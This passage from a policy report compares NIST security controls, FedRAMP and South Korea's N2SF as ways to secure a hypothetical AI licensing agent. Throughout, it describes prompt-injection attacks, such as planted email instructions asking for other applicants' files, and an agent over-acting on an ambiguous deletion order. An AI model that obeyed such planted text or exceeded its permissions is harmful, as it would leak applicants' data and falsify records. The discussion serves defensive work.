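NIST has postponed its drafts. It first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the first drafts to spring 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible, expected the predictive draft in summer and the agent draft in late summer or early autumn. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that NIST planned to finalise the guidance by 2027, though NIST had said in the January outline that the final versions would depend on available resources.

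NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) reports more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, which will inform the agent overlay. The same slides cover a separate project, a Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI, which describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve rather than specifying controls as an overlay does. People who commented on the draft profile wanted more on agents. Under NIST's sample text, each agent would have a unique identity, and passwords and keys would be kept in approved vaults instead of in prompts.

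#### What the predictive outline suggests about agents

For each control, the January outline lists the relevant stages in an AI system's life, any changes to the control's wording or parameters, and the codes of the attacks it addresses. NIST selects controls by mapping the attacks in its adversarial machine learning taxonomy to the catalogue. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and tailors the rest.

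This method could leave a gap in the agent overlay. The taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, so it has no attack code to map to controls for a manager's ambiguous order to "clear out" the expired licences. The catalogue contains controls that would help, such as those on backups, but NIST would have to select them on other grounds, perhaps from the broader risk assessment of each use case that is also part of its method.

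The outline also assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it. The assumption doesn't hold for the licensing agent if the office has rated it high-impact.

One sample control, which suggests checking incoming data for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", would be misleading for agents. The check is reasonable for the outline's predictive systems, such as one that scores job applicants' CVs. For agents, it relies on the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against. The check would let through a planted line asking for other applicants' files, because the line contains no system-level command.

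### Four existing controls and the licensing agent

Until the overlay appears, the office has to work out for itself how existing controls apply. Four of these controls cover most of the failures in the licensing examples.

#### Least privilege (AC-6)

STIG Viewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organisations to allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. The control also covers system processes, so it would apply even when no officer has asked the agent to do anything. The office can't justify letting an agent delete register entries if the agent's job is only to add them.

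The control doesn't define what counts as a task. An agent whose task is to "handle applications" arguably needs access to all 12,000 case files, since any of them might become relevant, while an agent assigned one café's application needs only one file. The January outline explicitly applies least privilege to AI agents and suggests identities that programs don't share. It expects permissions to change over an AI system's life but doesn't mention changing them from one application to the next.

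Least privilege also does not cover supervision. An agent allowed to add one permit has the same privilege whether an officer approves the entry first or nobody looks at it until the following month.

#### Information-flow enforcement (AC-4)

This control requires a system to enforce the organisation's rules on where information may go, within the system and between connected systems. The office could decide that criminal-record checks never leave the case-file system and that replies go only to the applicant's registered address. Software would then have to block any tool call that broke either rule.

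But an approved flow can still carry an attack. The office wants applications to reach the agent, so an email with a planted instruction arrives by a permitted route. The basic AC-4 control doesn't distinguish between the agent reading the email for facts and obeying it. An optional extension of AC-4 could help by using labels attached to data, much as FIDES does. None of the baselines includes this extension, so it is an obvious candidate for the agent overlay.

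#### Audit records (AU-3)

Audit records must show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. A related control, AU-9, protects the records from unauthorised changes and deletion. Together, these requirements rule out shared accounts that hide which program acted and logs that the agent can erase.

The hypothetical procurement agent's log could have satisfied AU-3 without containing any information about the attacker. At the moderate baseline and above, an extension lets organisations specify additional content for their records. The office could use it to require the identifiers, but not the full text, of every email and attachment in the agent's context.

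#### Separation of duties (AC-5)

Under AC-5, an organisation identifies duties that different people should perform and sets access rights to match. If one officer used to assess stall applications and another granted the permits, a dishonest officer would have needed a colleague's help to issue a false permit.

The control refers to the duties of individuals, so an office might overlook it when one agent takes over both jobs. Splitting the work between two agents formally restores the separation, but two agents running the same model may obey the same planted instruction without conspiring. If each independently obeyed 3% of hostile applications, both would obey only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of them. If wording that fooled the first agent had a 50% chance of fooling the second, both would obey 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%, about 17 times as many. An officer or a fixed rule in the register would be a better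 second check.

#### When the agent is rated low

The Department of Education's access control standard (2023) applies AC-4, AC-5 and AC-6 to moderate and high systems but not to low ones. The unsettled question of how to rate an agent therefore matters more. If an office rated its agent low, its baseline would omit three of the four controls, and an overlay that assumed a moderate baseline might never add them back.

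### Authorising a system that contains an agent

Federal agencies authorise systems through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which NIST designed to work for any technology without modification. An agency that ran the licensing register would take these steps:

1. It prepares by naming the people responsible and deciding where the system's boundary lies.
2. It sets the system's impact level.
3. It selects a baseline and tailors it.
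4. It puts the controls in place.
5. An assessor checks whether they work.
6. A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, authorises the system to operate.
7. The agency monitors the system and reviews significant changes.

The framework lets the agency include the agent in the register's authorisation or treat it as a separate system with a documented connection. Including it lets one official see the whole route from email to permit. With two authorisations, one official might accept the agent's risk because the register checks the agent's entries, while the other accepts the register's risk because only authorised accounts can write to it.

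An assessor can confirm that the agent has its own account and that the log is read-only without learning how often the agent obeys planted instructions. FDD wants NIST to add agent-specific procedures to SP 800-53A, the catalogue's guide for assessors. Penetration tests would have to cover prompt injection, tool misuse, poisoned memory and attacks that spread between agents. Agencies would test at the first authorisation and again after significant model updates or configuration changes.

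Repeated tests matter because a model provider can change how an agent behaves without changing its permissions. NIST's January outline warns that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and this is surely true of agents too. An agency could treat every new model version as a significant change. To test each version quickly, it would need an automated set of hostile applications, which people would have to keep rewriting.

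Guidance on incident response is also unfinished. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, covered attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions or unintended actions. The future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes updating the agency's incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

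#### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Many agencies will get their AI models from a cloud provider. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse a security assessment of a cloud service instead of repeating it. Its low, moderate and high levels build on the same catalogue of controls. Each agency still decides whether to authorise its own use of the service.

For the licensing agent, a FedRAMP authorisation would cover the provider's side of the boundary, such as servers, staff and patching. It wouldn't show whether the agency had given the agent too many case files, or whether the register rejected ten-year renewals. The service's authorisation level also has to match the impact level of the information it receives. If the agent sends high-impact information to a model service with only a moderate authorisation, the agency would have to find another service,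 keep that information out of the prompt, or have an official accept the lower authorisation.

An agency should also check what the authorisation covers. A provider might first offer a chatbot and later let it send email or run code. Even if the model stayed the same, an assessment of the chatbot would provide little information about the new tools.

### South Korea's three data grades

South Korean public institutions traditionally kept their internal networks separate from the internet, so an official might have one computer for internal work and another for the web. This network separation protected strongly against data theft. Even a hijacked agent on the internal network would have had no direct way to send case files to an outsider. But the agent also couldn't have read applicants' emails or called a model in a commercial cloud, so it would have been of little use to a licensing office.

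The National Intelligence Service, which sets security policy for public institutions, announced a replacement in September 2024. It issued a draft of the National Network Security Framework (N2SF) in January 2025 and a first full version that September. Institutions sort their information into three grades:

- **Classified** information includes state secrets and material on matters such as defence, diplomacy and criminal investigations.
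- **Sensitive** information is other non-public information whose release could harm individuals or the state, including personal data.
- **Open** information is everything else.

An institution then grades its systems by the information they handle, identifies threats and selects controls in areas such as permissions, authentication, isolation and data movement. N2SF also provides model designs for common situations, including the use of generative AI from an official's work computer. Because an institution can protect open information less strictly, it no longer has to cut every work computer off from outside services.

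#### An agent that crosses grades

In a Korean licensing office, the published list of licences would be open, while home addresses and criminal-record checks would be sensitive. Suppose the case files are on a sensitive system and the mailbox is on an open one. A single café application could then cross between grades several times:

| Step | Direction | What the office would have to control |
|---|---|---|
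| The agent reads the owner's email | Open to sensitive | Malicious files and planted instructions |
| It sends details of the case to a commercial model | Sensitive to open | Personal data leaving the office |
| It publishes the permit | Sensitive to open | Which fields become public |
| It replies to the owner | Sensitive to open | Whether the letter contains anyone else's data |

The second crossing may be the hardest to avoid, because the model has to read something to decide. The office could run the model inside the sensitive zone or remove personal details before each request. Removing them is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent needs the address to find the right pavement.

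Grading by data makes the three outward crossings easy to see, and the office can put a check at each. It helps less with the inward crossing, because scanners at a network boundary look for malicious code and a planted instruction is ordinary text. Once the email is in the sensitive zone, the agent may act on it there without crossing another boundary.

N2SF's grades also depend mainly on the harm from disclosure. The licence list is graded open because anyone may read it, even though a false entry could be dangerous. Since the grade doesn't reflect that danger, a Korean office would have to choose controls that protect the list's accuracy.

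Adoption of N2SF began with pilot projects in 2025. An institution has to sort its information before it can relax any restrictions, which is slow work for an office with 12,000 case files, many of which mix public and personal details. Grading every file as sensitive would be simplest, but the office would lose much of the flexibility that N2SF is supposed to provide.

### Grading systems and grading data

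| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a grade | A system, from the information on it | Information first, then the systems that handle it |
| Basis of the grade | Harm from lost confidentiality, integrity or availability | Mainly harm from disclosure |
| How new technology fits in | Overlays that adjust the controls | Model designs with suggested controls |
| What happens when data moves | The organisation writes its own flow rules, under AC-4 | A move between grades needs controls of its own |
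| What an office could miss | A low-rated mailbox that steers a high-rated register | A public record that an agent falsifies |

An agent's work consists largely of moving information from one place to another. South Korea's N2SF suits agents in this respect because it focuses more on those movements than American impact levels do.

The American design better reflects the register's importance because it rates integrity separately. For the licensing office, a false permit is more dangerous than a leak of the permit list, which is already public.

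The United States also has rules for particular kinds of data. ISOO (2026), a notice from the office that oversees the government's handling of classified information, covers the use of AI with classified and controlled unclassified information. A federal agency's AI agent may therefore fall under both a system level and a data category. An agency could combine the U.S. and South Korean approaches by listing every connection the agent makes, as N2SF would encourage, and rating the integrity of both ends.

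### Whether the existing catalogue is enough

NIST is assuming for now that controls for AI will be largely similar to those for other software. In May, Pillitteri described the forthcoming guidance as "not a rip and replace" but a way to add to what organisations already have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies likewise advise organisations to handle agents within their established cyber security frameworks. One practical advantage is that agencies already have staff, assessors and contracts built around those frameworks. A separate regime for agents would also need to specify who protects the database that an agent shares with ordinary programs.

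FDD argues that these frameworks assume deterministic software, which carries out predefined instructions and nothing more. It finds weaknesses in three NIST publications:

- SP 800-160, on systems engineering, has no way to control what an agent may do when it reaches for an outside tool.
- SP 800-218, on secure software development, has an extension for generative AI that covers building a model but not running an agent.
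- SP 800-53 leaves gaps in access control, identification, auditing and supply chain security. For example, it assumes that an organisation can attribute each action to a specific actor, which is difficult if agents create other agents.

FDD's criticism of SP 800-53 is partly right. Least privilege already applies to processes as well as people, so FDD overstates the case if it means that the catalogue doesn't cover software that acts for someone. The catalogue also includes controls for labelling data and adding detail to logs. An office could apply these to agents today, but the baselines don't direct it to, and a small office may never find them among hundreds of controls.

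FDD's strongest proposal is for federal procurement rules to adopt "least agency", a principle from the security organisation OWASP under which an agent receives only the autonomy its task requires. Removing the need for an officer's approval would then count as an increase in risk even if the agent's permissions stayed the same, a change that least privilege misses. China's draft AI grade would probably reflect that change too.

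FDD and NIST are closer than talk of "new standards" suggests. FDD writes that the task is "not to invent a new security philosophy" and calls the overlay project the right way to close the gaps. It mainly wants NIST to move faster, put the two agent overlays first and issue interim guidance for agencies that can't wait. NIST's concept paper, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, acknowledges that AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software".

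Mahmood (2026) makes similar requests for a different reason in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He wants agencies to use more agents and argues that security worries are holding them back. He suggests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish voluntary guidance for both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, with open-source tools for organisations that can't build their own. An overlay that assumed a moderate baseline for everyone would only partly meet this request, because approving café tables and handling classified files need different safeguards.

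Mahmood also proposes that Congress set minimum security standards for all large AI developers. SP 800-53 can require an agency to demand evidence of testing from its supplier, but a city office has little influence over how a developer trains a model, and tailoring the controls cannot change that. If the office is one of thousands of small customers, its main choices are to accept the product, restrict the product's access or buy another one.

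NIST's speed is a better reason for concern than the structure of its catalogue. NIST can update the catalogue when it has a specific change to make, as it did in August 2025, when Release 5.2.0 added controls on log formats, the causes of software failures and resilient design. The agent overlay requires more judgement, because NIST has to recommend controls for products that change every few months. Waiting for a complete version could leave agencies without advice while they make their first mistakes. An early draft with a few controls, such as separate identities, fixed limits in the receiving system and logs of what the agent read, would be more useful to them.

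Any group can write an overlay, so agencies don't have to wait for NIST. For example, a hundred licensing offices could agree on one for permit agents and share the cost of testing it. Their overlay could require the register to enforce its own rules and officers to approve anything involving gas or fire. The offices could then replace parts of it when NIST publishes its own overlay.
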